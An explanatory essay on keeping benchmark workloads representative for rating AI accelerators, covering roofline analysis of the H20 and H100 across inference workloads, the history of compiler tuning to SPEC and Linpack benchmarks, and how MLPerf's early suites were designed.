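# Keeping reference benchmark workloads representative for rating AI accelerators

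## Why an accelerator's rating depends on the workload

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs AI models fast, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the work in a modern model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of those multiplications at once on thousands of small arithmetic units. The numbers (the model's parameters, or weights, and the intermediate results) are stored in memory beside the arithmetic units and have to be moved to them first.

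An AI accelerator's speed depends on the program it runs. The usual solution is to test every chip on the same reference workload, which is a model, a dataset and a set of rules, so that anyone can compare the chips' speeds. MLPerf, the best-known suite of reference workloads for AI, appears in numbered rounds, and its organisers have repeatedly had to replace its workloads as AI work changed.

An international agreement that capped or counted computing power would need such speeds too. A country's chips vary in make and age, so to add them up the parties must rate each type, normally by its speed relative to one reference chip. When that chip is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, the unit is the H100-equivalent. If a chip is rated too low, its owner has computing power that isn't counted toward the cap. No such treaty is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026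 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats both as confidence-building measures, without enforcement or verification, rather than arms control.

### The roofline bound

Two speeds on a chip's specification sheet matter most here. Peak throughput is the theoretical maximum number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second in a given number format. A chip can typically do twice as many on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units.

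Any piece of work needs some number of operations and some number of bytes moved. At best the chip does both at the same time, so the work takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

time ≥ max (operations / peak throughput, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline bound, after the shape of its graph. Attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the work does for each byte it moves, until it levels off at the chip's ridge point. The ridge point is the chip's peak throughput divided by its bandwidth. Work below that intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not shorten it, while work above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

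### What each kind of work asks of the chip

Training sets a model's weights. The chips pass a large batch of text through the model, measure the error, run the calculation backwards to find how each weight should change, and repeat. Thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) share each fetch of the weights, so intensity is high. Peak throughput and the links between chips usually limit training speed, since a large run spans many chips.

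Running a trained language model involves two stages with very different needs. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) puts the intensity of prefill with 16-bit weights at roughly one operation per byte for every token in the prompt. A 2,000-token prompt therefore gives about 2,000 operations per byte, which makes prefill compute-bound. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch all the weights again for each token. Each weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. The ridge of an H100 is at about 295 operations per byte, so Singh concludes that no rewriting of the code can bring its arithmetic units above a fraction of one per cent of their capacity when it decodes for a single user.

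An experiment on a single chip confirms the split. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that lowering the clock speed of Nvidia's H200, which slows arithmetic, slowed prefill, while the main decode operations waited on memory at any clock speed.

Operators usually decode requests in batches, so that one fetch of the weights serves every request in the batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to a single warehouse trip for many orders. With 16-bit weights, the arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications, in FLOPs per byte, equals the batch size, so a batch of around 295 would bring an H100 to its ridge point.

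Batching does nothing, however, for the KV cache. This is the store of intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for all the text so far, which spares the model from recomputing them at each step. Each request has its own cache, and decode rereads the whole of it for every new token. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

For Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), the formula gives 327,680 bytes of cache per token. The weights take 140 GB. A single request with 128,000 tokens of context adds 42 GB, and one with a million adds 328 GB, more than four H100s can hold. The model performs only about 8 operations per byte of cache it reads, however large the batch. By these figures, the cache accounts for more memory traffic than the weights beyond about 427,000 tokens for one request,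 but beyond only about 6,700 tokens per request in a batch of 64. Long context therefore brings decode back below the ridge after batching has raised it above.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model complicates the count again. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, the experts, so the number of operations per token is small. But different tokens need different experts, and the chip must fetch every expert that any token in the batch uses. If the model has E experts per layer, each token uses k of them and the routing is even, then a batch of B tokens touches on average this share:

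1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, works this out for a model with 256 experts, of which each token uses 8. One token uses 3 per cent of the experts, and a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87 per cent. The accelerator then has to read nearly all of the weights from memory, but each expert in use serves only two or three tokens on average. With 16-bit weights, the expert layers perform about 2.3 operations per byte, compared with 64 for a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token). The expert layers would need a batch of well over a thousand tokens to reach 40 operations per byte.

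Reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer, shift the balance from prefill to decode because they produce so many more tokens. They also lengthen the context over which each new token is decoded, which Singh describes as moving from about a thousand tokens per request towards a hundred thousand or a million. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many full answers and the training procedure reinforces the good ones. Writing those answers is decode, so it is no longer safe to assume that training is compute-bound.

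### The H100 and the H20

NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. According to a footnote in the datasheet, the throughput figure is for computation with "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic on specially pruned weights, and is half as large without it. Ordinary models do not use sparsity, so the figure to compare is about 989 teraFLOP/s. The H100 NVL has 16 per cent less peak throughput than the SXM and 16 per cent more bandwidth, so a comparison also has to name the version.

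Nvidia made the H20 chip for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) gives it 148 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese company that runs large clusters of H20s, gives the same figures in a table comparing the H20 with the H800. The H800 is an earlier Nvidia chip with the same compute and bandwidth as the H100.

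An H20 has 0.15 times the throughput of an H100 on compute-bound work (148/989) and 1.19 times on memory-bound work (4.0/3.35). The H20 becomes compute-bound at 37 operations per byte, and the H100 at 295. Between those intensities, the H20 is limited by compute and the H100 by bandwidth, so the ratio of their throughputs is 44 divided by the intensity, and the chips are equal at 44 operations per byte.

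Suppose that Llama-3-70B is decoding a batch of 64 requests, each with 1,000 tokens of context, and that the operator spreads the model evenly over enough chips, either H20s or H100s. One step takes about 9.1 trillion operations and moves 161 GB. At the speed of a single H20, the arithmetic takes 62 milliseconds and the memory traffic 40, so the step takes at least 62. At the speed of a single H100, they take 9 and 48 milliseconds, so the step takes at least 48. The H20 therefore rates 0.78 relative to the H100. If each context grows to 128,000 tokens while the model, batch size and chips stay the same, the operations rise to 30 trillion and the traffic to 2,824 GB. Memory traffic is then the limit on both chips, and the H20's rating rises to 1.19.

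| Work | Operations per byte | H20 rating (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | about 2,000 | 0.15 |
| Decode, batch of 256, context of 1,000 | 163 | 0.27 |
| Decode, batch of 64, context of 1,000 | 57 | 0.78 |
| Decode, batch of 64, context of 128,000 | 11 | 1.19 |
| Decode, batch of 1, context of 1,000 | 1 | 1.19 |

The highest rating in the table is eight times the lowest, which is also the ratio between the two chips' ridge points. These two ratios match for any pair of chips. If two chips have the same ridge point, a single rating describes their relative performance at every intensity. The further apart their ridge points are, the more the rating depends on the workload. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) collects specifications that show how unusual the H20 is.

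| Chip | Peak, dense BF16 (teraFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Rating if compute-bound | Rating if memory-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 | 3.7 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 2.28 | 2.39 |

By this calculation, the choice of workload barely changes the B200's rating but changes the A100's by a factor of nearly two. It also reverses the relative ranking of the H200 and the Gaudi 3.

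Measurements on working systems support the general picture, with reservations. In November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie claimed in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, apparently the H20, which their headline names, would beat the H100 by over 20 per cent at running language models. That is close to the memory-bound figure of 1.19, and could be true only of decode. A more recent comparison sets a later H20, with 141 GB of memory, against Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300, which has about 45.6 times the peak throughput, in the number formats that each chip used, and 1.67 times the bandwidth. According to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), the best speeds for a single request on that model, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, were 383.7 tokens per second on the B300 and 271 on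 the H20. The ratio of 1.42 is far below 45.6, though it probably understates the B300's advantage, because the engineers tuned the H20 system themselves and took the B300 result from a published report.

Zhang and colleagues also measured an H20 on both sides of its ridge. They used speculative decoding, in which a drafting step that takes little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. This adds arithmetic but reduces memory traffic. With one request at a time, drafting more tokens raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With a batch of 32, which already used all of the chip's arithmetic capacity, drafting more tokens lowered output from 675 to 554 tokens per second.

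### What the bound leaves out

The roofline bound is a minimum time, and real systems take appreciably longer. For language models, its most serious omission is memory capacity. The long-context batch above needs 2,824 GB, which requires at least 36 H100s of 80 GB each but only 30 H20s of 96 GB. The ratio of 1.19 ignores this difference. Capacity also limits batch size, which in turn affects intensity. The H200 has 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100 and the same peak throughput, yet NVIDIA advertises 1.9 times the speed on Llama 2 70B. Vendor claims deserve some suspicion, but this one is plausible because, if the weights take 70 GB, an H100 has 10 GB left for all its users' KV caches and an H200 has 71 GB.

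Performance also depends on the links between chips, because large models run on many chips that must exchange results at every layer. Zhang and colleagues ran the same MoE model on H20s with the experts spread over either 16 or 32 chips. With 32 chips, more of the traffic had to leave the fast links inside each server, and at a batch size of 32 the output per chip dropped from 675 to 585 tokens per second. The H20's links within a server are more than twice as fast as the H800's, but a rating based only on peak throughput and memory bandwidth does not include link speed.

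Software accounts for much of the rest. Liu found that a cluster of H20s delivered 81 per cent of the listed memory bandwidth, 89 per cent of the peak throughput in an 8-bit format, and, for the small messages that decode sends between chips, 43 GB/s over a network rated at 100 GB/s. Better code can change a result much more than that. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro work, LMSYS raised the output of each H20 from 320 to 703 tokens per second through successive versions of the serving software, with the same hardware, context length and number of requests.

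The roofline bound can't explain one set of measurements. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) compares three accelerators as they decode with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, at a fixed batch size. The H800 leads throughout. The BI-V150 starts ahead of the A910X but declines as the context grows. The A910X has over three times the peak throughput of the BI-V150, more than twice the bandwidth and twice the memory, so the roofline would put it ahead of the BI-V150 at every context length. Differences in the chips' software, or in how the experimenters configured it, must explain the BI-V150's early lead. This is a good reason to run reference workloads rather than calculate ratings from specification sheets.

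### What makes a reference workload representative

A reference workload is representative if it puts chips in the same order as the work people really run, with the same ratios between them, so that a chip with twice the score does twice the real work. A test can get the order right and the ratios wrong. The A100, the H100 and the B200 come in the same order whether the work is compute-bound or memory-bound, so a compute-bound test would rank them correctly for an operator who only does decode. But it would rate the A100 at 0.32, when its rating for that work should be 0.60. A buyer choosing between the three might never notice the error, but it would matter in an international agreement that adds up ratings, because errors in the ratios would distort the total for a country with many of the affected chips.

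A benchmark workload has to specify more than the model. Ant Group sells access to DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) reasoning model, at several levels of service on the same H20 chips. Zhang and colleagues run 48 requests per chip when the service promises a new token every 70 milliseconds, and each chip produces 714 tokens per second. When the promise is 30 milliseconds, they can run only 12 requests per chip, and output falls to 423 tokens per second. A test therefore has to match the prompt length, answer length, batch size and permitted delay, as well as the routing of tokens to experts if the model is an MoE. In live traffic, some experts are far busier than others. When the DeepSeek-V4-Pro engineers tuned their prefill code to recorded routing instead of an artificial range, the wait for the first token fell by 11 per cent in LMSYS's comparison. A test that spread tokens evenly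 across experts would not have shown that improvement.

A representative workload can stop being representative in two ways. First, actual use can change. Users send longer prompts and developers switch to MoE and reasoning models, while the test still measures what people ran some years earlier. In the Llama example, this would leave the H20 with a rating of 0.78 long after the correct rating had risen to 1.19. Second, vendors can fit the chip or its software to the test, so that scores rise faster than speed on any other work, even if actual use has not changed. Comparing the test with records of actual use shows whether use has changed, but the only way to detect fitting is to run the chip on similar work that the vendor did not know about in advance.

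A biased test can be hard to tell from a correct rating, since model designers also fit their models to the chips they have. *GQLA* (2026) describes a case in attention, the part of a language model that reads the KV cache. An attention design whose arithmetic intensity is tuned to the H800's ridge point becomes compute-bound on the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory, and leaves part of that memory's bandwidth unused. A reference workload built on such a model would lower the H20-3e's rating. Whether the lower rating is biased or correct depends on how many of the chip's users run models of that design.

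## How processor benchmarks aged and were tuned for before AI suites

In the 1980s, CPU makers found that benchmarks fell behind actual use and that vendors tuned products to the tests. The makers responded with a suite of real programs, which a consortium of vendors replaces every few years.

### Dhrystone and its contemporaries

Computer makers of the time often advertised speed in millions of instructions per second. But one chip's instruction may do several times the work of another's. In *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, Dixit likens comparing instructions across chips to comparing Latin and Greek. A standard program avoids this problem because every machine has to do the same work. Reinhold Weicker of Siemens wrote a popular one, Dhrystone, in 1984. It is a synthetic benchmark, which performs no useful task but mixes operations in the proportions he thought typical of real software.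 Whetstone, from 1976, did the same for floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractional parts.

Both programs fit in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data, so they are poor tests of main memory performance. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a chip's instructions, can also distort their results. *Synthetic Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, says an optimising compiler can easily discard 25 per cent of Dhrystone's code, such as the overhead of loops that run only once. Weicker himself pointed out in 1999, in remarks reprinted by the embedded-computing benchmark group EEMBC, that Dhrystone is short and reads no input file, so special optimisations can help it more than they help normal programs. A program without input computes the same thing every time, so a compiler can do part of the work in advance.

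In *Dhrystone Benchmark*, Weicker (1988) tried to repair the test with a second version and rules for measuring with it. In *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance*, Weicker (1989) complained that chip makers credited the whole score to their processors and often didn't mention the compiler.

### SPEC's first suite

In October 1988 Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), in cooperation with the magazine *E. E. Times*. A year later SPEC released ten programs, most of them real applications, including a C compiler, a circuit simulator and a quantum chemistry code. SPEC distributes source code, so each vendor compiles the same programs for its own machine. The score on each program is a ratio:

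SPECratio = time on the reference machine / time on the tested machine

The reference machine was DEC's VAX 780, which therefore scores 1. The headline figure, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product). According to Dixit, SPEC chose the geometric mean partly because it is relatively immune to variation on individual programs, but results on one program, matrix300, still affected it too much.

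### How compilers broke matrix300

This program only multiplied matrices of 300 rows and 300 columns. Computing one row of the result required one row of the first matrix and all of the second. At 8 bytes per number, the second matrix took 720,000 bytes, while Dixit's tables list a 64 KB data cache for IBM's Powerstation 550. By the time the program began the next row, most of the second matrix was no longer in the cache, so the processor had to fetch it from main memory for each of the 300 rows.

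A compiler can avoid most of those fetches by blocking, which rearranges the loops so that the program works on small square tiles of each matrix. Three tiles of 50 by 50 numbers, one from each input and one from the result, take 60,000 bytes and fit in the cache together. The program does all the multiplications between the two input tiles before fetching others, so it uses each number 50 times per fetch. It now fetches the second matrix from main memory six times instead of 300. Each matrix product still takes 54 million operations, so blocking raises the arithmetic intensity used in the roofline bound, and the program goes from memory-bound to compute-bound.

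*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, another textbook supplement, gives the Powerstation 550's scores with an ordinary and an enhanced compiler. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster and raised its ratio to 729.8, while the other programs' ratios ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. Eight of the ten programs' scores did not change. A ninefold gain on one program raises the geometric mean of all ten by about 25 per cent, and the mean of the six floating-point programs by about 44 per cent. SPEC had included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, but the blocked version hardly used it.

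Engineers at several companies had reason to buy or develop blocking, since matrix300 spent 99 per cent of its running time in a single line. The compiler writers broke no rule by using it. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case calls blocking legitimate and useful, and objects only that matrix300 carried so much weight in the SPECmark that the score overstated how much blocking helps real applications.

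SPEC left matrix300 out of its next suite, in January 1992. By then, some machines finished it in under six seconds, which was too short to measure well. Its input data were also constants in the program text, so an aggressive compiler could have computed most of the answer before the program ran. All the programs in the new suite read their input from disk files.

The change of suite altered the ratios between machines as well as their scores. Case reports that IBM's Powerstation 560 scored 40 per cent lower on floating-point work under the 1992 suite than under the 1989 one, while Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored only 17 per cent lower. By Dixit's figures, the IBM machine fell from 5.2 times the Sun's speed to 3.8 times. SPEC had changed several programs at once, so matrix300 may not explain the whole difference. But a buyer who relied on the old score would have overestimated IBM's advantage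 on the newer, broader set of programs by more than a third.

### Telling a good optimisation from a fitted one

Vendors then found another weak program, eqntott, which converts logic equations into truth tables and was in both the 1989 and 1992 suites. *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995) reports that eqntott spent about 80 per cent of its time in one very small routine, which compares two lists of 16-bit numbers until it finds a difference. Some compilers began loading two or four of the numbers at once. Others inserted an extra check that skipped the rest of the comparison when two numbers were equal.

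Weicker proposed checking whether an optimisation produces correct code for all other programs, and whether it also speeds up programs similar but not identical to the benchmark. He did not think a high score, or even suspicious-looking machine code, proved that anyone had broken the rules. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone, a company that published compiler tests, ran these checks with near-copies of the benchmark eqntott. Some compilers generated excellent code for eqntott but poor code for programs that differed only slightly. Worse, some generated the eqntott code for programs that looked similar but did something different, so the output was wrong. Results on near-copies remain the most direct evidence that a compiler was fitted to a benchmark, though Weicker called designing near-copies "more of an art".

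SPEC's members disagreed on whether SPEC should rule on particular optimisations, but they agreed that a program which spends most of its time in one small routine makes a bad benchmark, however useful it is otherwise. In *gcc as benchmark?*, Mashey (1995) wrote that benchmarks degrade however carefully people choose them, sometimes because compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them" and sometimes because compilers improve in the ordinary way, as happened with matrix300.

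SPEC also limited how far vendors could tune. Vendors had been choosing separate compiler settings for each program, in one case 18 for a single program, which few customers would ever do. While the 1992 suite was in use, SPEC added baseline rules to limit what it later called "esoteric compiler technology". Under the CPU 2017 version of these rules (SPEC, 2020), a vendor must report a base score, with one common set of options for every program in a suite, and may add a peak score with options chosen for each program.

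### libquantum and the Intel compiler

SPEC's later suite, CPU2006, included *462.libquantum*, a program that simulates a quantum computer factorising a number. *Heroic LLVM optimizations* (Renau, 2017) compared scores Renau measured on an Intel 6700K processor using gcc, a free compiler, with published results from Intel's own compiler. On libquantum, gcc scored 23.1 and Intel's compiler scored 535, about 23 times as high. The next largest gap among the twelve integer programs was a factor of three.

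Renau thought most of the difference came from loop transformations and changes to the layout of data in memory. A program may store its data as a list of records, each with several fields. If a loop needs only one field, the chip still fetches the others with it. A compiler that stores each field in its own list avoids those extra fetches, so the gain comes from moving fewer bytes, as it did with matrix300.

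Intel's compiler scored 17.83 against 10.86 over all twelve programs, a lead of 64 per cent. Without libquantum the lead would have been 29 per cent, so more than half of it depended on one program. SPEC had known since matrix300 that a single program could inflate the overall score, but it still used the geometric mean.

SPEC was stricter with CPU 2017. Its rule 1.4 requires the methods behind a score to improve performance "for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". By January 2024 SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler violated this principle on the xalancbmk benchmarks (523.xalancbmk_r and 623.xalancbmk_s). In its notice on one of the results, SPEC (2023) objected that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a narrowly applicable transformation. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation.

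ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* counted over 2,500 published results with this notice, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* put the number above 2,600. Tom's Hardware traced the results to compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0. The word "invalidates" is too strong, since SPEC kept the scores in its database for historical reference, with the notice attached.

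The distortion in any one overall score was probably modest. The integer suite has ten programs, so a hypothetical 50 per cent gain on xalancbmk would raise the overall score by 4 per cent. It is more worrying that the optimisation passed SPEC's controls. One flagged result came from an xFusion server and used a compiler that Intel had built in March 2022. xFusion reported only a base score, but the rule on common options did not keep the optimisation out, because it was built into the compiler that every program shared. SPEC published the result in April 2023 and had flagged it by January 2024. SPEC reviews the results it publishes, but it employs no independent auditor and states in its rules that it assumes the tester is honest. MLPerf also has rules against tuning to the test.

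### How SPEC chooses and retires programs

According to Dixit, anyone could submit a program to SPEC in the early 1990s if a member of its steering committee sponsored it. Engineers from 10 to 15 companies then spent five or six days at a "bench-a-thon", getting the candidates to run on all of their machines. A program needed approval from two-thirds of the steering committee, then 30 to 60 days of testing by the wider membership, and then the members' vote. SPEC recorded the reasons for each rejection, and a sponsor could try again for the next suite. SPEC has also run public searches for candidates for its recent suites.

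Eight computer and chip makers sat on the steering committee, and each had to contribute at least one full-time engineer. Dixit admits that the members asked themselves which workload would make a particular system look best. Under the two-thirds rule, six of the eight had to agree, so no vendor could push through a program that suited it alone. But computer users had no vote unless they belonged to a member company.

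| Suite | Released | Next suite released | Time as newest suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 (CPU89) | October 1989 | January 1992 | 2.3 years |
| CPU92 | January 1992 | August 1995 | 3.6 years |
| CPU95 | August 1995 | December 1999 | 4.3 years |
| CPU2000 | December 1999 | 2006 | about 7 years |
| CPU2006 | 2006 | June 2017 | about 11 years |
| CPU 2017 | June 2017 | May 2026 | 8.9 years |

The dates come mainly from SPEC's list of its own suites. Early on, SPEC replaced its programs about as fast as compiler writers learned to optimize for them. *Fading Into The Sunset* (Reilly, 1996) gives three reasons for retiring CPU92 after three and a half years: applications had grown, some of the programs ran in under five seconds on fast machines, and SPEC wanted to give vendors "a moving target" so that they would gain less from tuning for one program. Later suites lasted two or three times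 as long, and libquantum was a tuning target for about eleven years.

SPEC continues to accept results for an old suite for a time after releasing its successor. It did so for eleven months with CPU92 and will do so for about six with CPU 2017, until November 2026. After that, anyone who publishes a CPU 2017 score must state that SPEC has retired the suite.

The new suite, CPU 2026, has 52 programs instead of 43. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* counts 38 of them as new and 14 as updated versions of programs from the old suite. Compilers still affect scores a great deal. In the month of release, jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) tested the suite's chess program, Stockfish, with and without a standard option that lets the compiler use every instruction the chip supports. The option raised the score from 6.4 to 12. Stockfish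 has three runs, and nearly all of the gain came from the two that evaluate positions with a small neural network, which more than doubled in speed. The option wasn't designed for SPEC, so it would pass Weicker's tests, yet it changes the program's score as much as a new generation of chips might.

### Measuring what a suite covers

The number of programs in a suite is a poor guide to how much real work it represents. Two programs from different fields may load a chip in the same way, so the geometric mean can count the same behaviour twice.

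The early checks counted instructions. Dixit's chapter profiles the 1992 suite on a Sun SPARCstation 2, using a tool that records every instruction a program executes. In the integer programs, memory reads and writes made up 17 to 33 per cent of instructions. In the floating-point programs, the share of floating-point operations varied far more, from 4 to 56 per cent. The lowest share was in the circuit simulator, which did hardly any floating-point arithmetic on the input SPEC had chosen, even though it was one of the fourteen programs in the floating-point suite. Case cites a Hewlett-Packard analysis which found that a 32 KB cache could supply nearly all the instructions each of the 20 programs executed, so the suite could not show how well a machine handled larger code. Case thought the programs might have unusually small cores, or that real software might also spend most of its time in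 a small part of its code.

Researchers later automated this kind of comparison. They run each program on several machines and record how often it misses the cache, mispredicts a branch and so on. Principal component analysis condenses these counts into a few combined measures, and a clustering method groups programs with similar results. Programs in the same cluster are largely redundant, and real applications far from every cluster reveal a gap in the suite. CPU 2017, for example, expanded its coverage of AI and dropped speech recognition and electronic design. By this method, dropping those two areas matters only if no remaining program stresses a chip in the same way.

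### Linpack, the TOP500 and HPCG

Supercomputing, by contrast, kept one workload. Linpack began in 1976 as Jack Dongarra's library of linear algebra routines, and the benchmark solved a system of equations with a 100-by-100 matrix, which was large at the time. By the early 1990s the matrix fit comfortably in many machines' caches, and Dixit wanted to retire Linpack along with Dhrystone and Whetstone.

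Linpack remained useful because its problem size could grow. The TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993, ranks machines by their performance on a version of Linpack that lets each operator choose the matrix size. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations on n² numbers, so a bigger matrix means more arithmetic per number. With blocking, the technique that ended matrix300's usefulness as a benchmark, the work stays compute-bound on even the largest machines. The answer is also easy to check by substituting it back into the equations.

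Much scientific software has a far lower arithmetic intensity. Dongarra and Michael Heroux therefore proposed a second benchmark in 2013, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). It solves equations whose matrix is sparse, meaning that almost all entries are zero, and stores only the nonzero ones. Each pass through the matrix performs one multiplication and one addition per stored entry. An entry occupies about 12 bytes, 8 for its value and 4 for its position, so the intensity is about one operation per six bytes. Blocking helps little, because each pass uses an entry only once.

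In the November 2022 lists, the American machine Frontier scored about 1,100 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second) on Linpack and 14 on HPCG, while Japan's Fugaku scored 442 and 16. Frontier ran HPCG at 1.3 per cent of its Linpack speed, and Fugaku at 3.6 per cent. Frontier was therefore 2.5 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 0.88 times as fast on HPCG. The ranking of the H20 and the H100 reverses in the same way between prefill and decode.

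The TOP500 still ranks machines by Linpack and publishes their HPCG scores alongside. Keeping Linpack lets anyone compare a machine from 1993 with a current one, but the ranking favours arithmetic over memory. SPEC's scores follow real software more closely, but scores from different suites can't be compared directly. A period of overlap between suites does not fully solve this, even when the reference machine stays the same, as it did in 1992. The new floating-point score was 0.60 times the old one for IBM's Powerstation 560 and 0.83 times for the SPARCstation 2, so no single factor could convert all the old scores. The overlap also let vendors choose which scores to quote. Eight months after the 1992 suite appeared, Case found many of them still quoting results from the 1989 suite, which were usually higher.

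## How MLPerf was built, 2018 to 2022

AI hardware had no counterpart to SPEC until 2018. Baidu's DeepBench timed single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and so missed how they interact inside a model. Fathom timed whole models but ignored their accuracy. DAWNBench timed training up to a set accuracy, but entrants could change the model, so a fast result might be due more to the model's design than to the chip. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng et al., 2019) explains how MLPerf combined Fathom's range of models, DAWNBench's timing method and a consortium like SPEC. According to AIwire (2022), MLPerf launched in 2018 with a suite for training. A suite for inference, which means running a finished model, had its first round in October 2019.

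### Choosing the first workloads

Mattson and colleagues wanted a test that compared systems fairly, gave reproducible results and stayed cheap enough for small companies to enter. They picked workloads mainly for their relevance to business and research and for the variety of calculations they involved. They judged relevance using feedback from the companies and universities that supported MLPerf. They limited the first training suite to seven workloads because of cost.

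| Task | Model and data | Use it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ResNet-50, ImageNet photos | The customary test of AI hardware, and the base of many other vision models |
| Object detection, light | SSD, COCO photos | Real-time work such as driving, robotics and video analytics |
| Object detection, heavy | Mask R-CNN, COCO photos | Detection where accuracy matters more than delay |
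| Translation, recurrent | GNMT, English to German | Recurrent networks in general |
| Translation, non-recurrent | Transformer, English to German | Attention-based models |
| Recommendation | NCF, MovieLens film ratings | Suggestions on internet services |
| Reinforcement learning | MiniGo, games against itself | Game-playing and control systems |

MLPerf's designers kept the translation model GNMT, though it was less accurate than the Transformer, because the suite had no other recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, while a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in the whole sentence at once. The designers chose Go for reinforcement learning because most alternatives rely on a physics or video-game simulator, which would make a chip spend most of its time on computation unrelated to AI.

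Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, describe the five models of the first inference suite.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Operations per input (billions) | Use it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 8.2 | Photo search, sorting objects in factories |
| MobileNet | 4.2 | 1.1 | Image classification on phones |
| SSD-ResNet-34 | 36.3 | 433 | Detection in large images, for vehicles and robots |
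| SSD-MobileNet | 6.9 | 2.5 | Detection in small images, on phones |
| GNMT | 210 | not stated | Online translation |

The designers preferred mature models, which engineers already knew how to run well. They chose the first version of MobileNet over the second because more people used it. Mature models make results easier to reproduce, but a suite built from them will lag behind newer models because a model takes time to mature.

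The designers were also limited by the public data available. Car makers wanted a detection test on large images, but the designers found no good public set of large labelled photographs, so they enlarged smaller ones to 1,200 by 1,200 pixels.

### Timing a training run

The easiest measure of training speed is throughput, the number of operations or examples a system processes per second. But some ways of raising throughput slow the learning. ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through its data, or epochs, to reach the target accuracy when it learned from batches of some 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000 it could need more than 80, which Mattson and colleagues put at 30 per cent more computation. If the larger batches let a system process images 20 per cent faster, training would still take about 8 per cent longer. Low-precision number formats carry a similar risk. They speed up the arithmetic,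 but the loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of epochs, and with some formats the model never reaches the accuracy it would have had at higher precision.

MLPerf measures the time to train. The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the model reaches its quality target, which was 74.9 per cent accuracy for ResNet-50 in the first round. Such runs are expensive and their times vary. David Kanter, executive director of MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, calls the metric the "least bad choice" in *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance* (2021).

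The measured time excludes system start-up, one-off reformatting of the data and up to 20 minutes of compiling the model. If compilation counted, it would take up a far larger share of the time than in real work, because public data sets are much smaller than industrial ones and a large cluster can finish some workloads in minutes.

Two runs on the same machine with the same settings can need different numbers of epochs, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. MLPerf therefore asked for five runs of each vision workload and ten of each of the others, discarded the fastest and slowest, and averaged the rest. The designers chose these numbers so that 90 per cent of results from one system would fall within 5 per cent of each other for vision and within 10 per cent for other work. Medical image segmentation, a later addition, needed 40 runs, according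 to Dell Technologies. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* puts the variation that remains after averaging at very roughly 2.5 per cent either way for imaging workloads and 5 per cent for the others. A smaller difference between two chips is weak evidence of which is faster.

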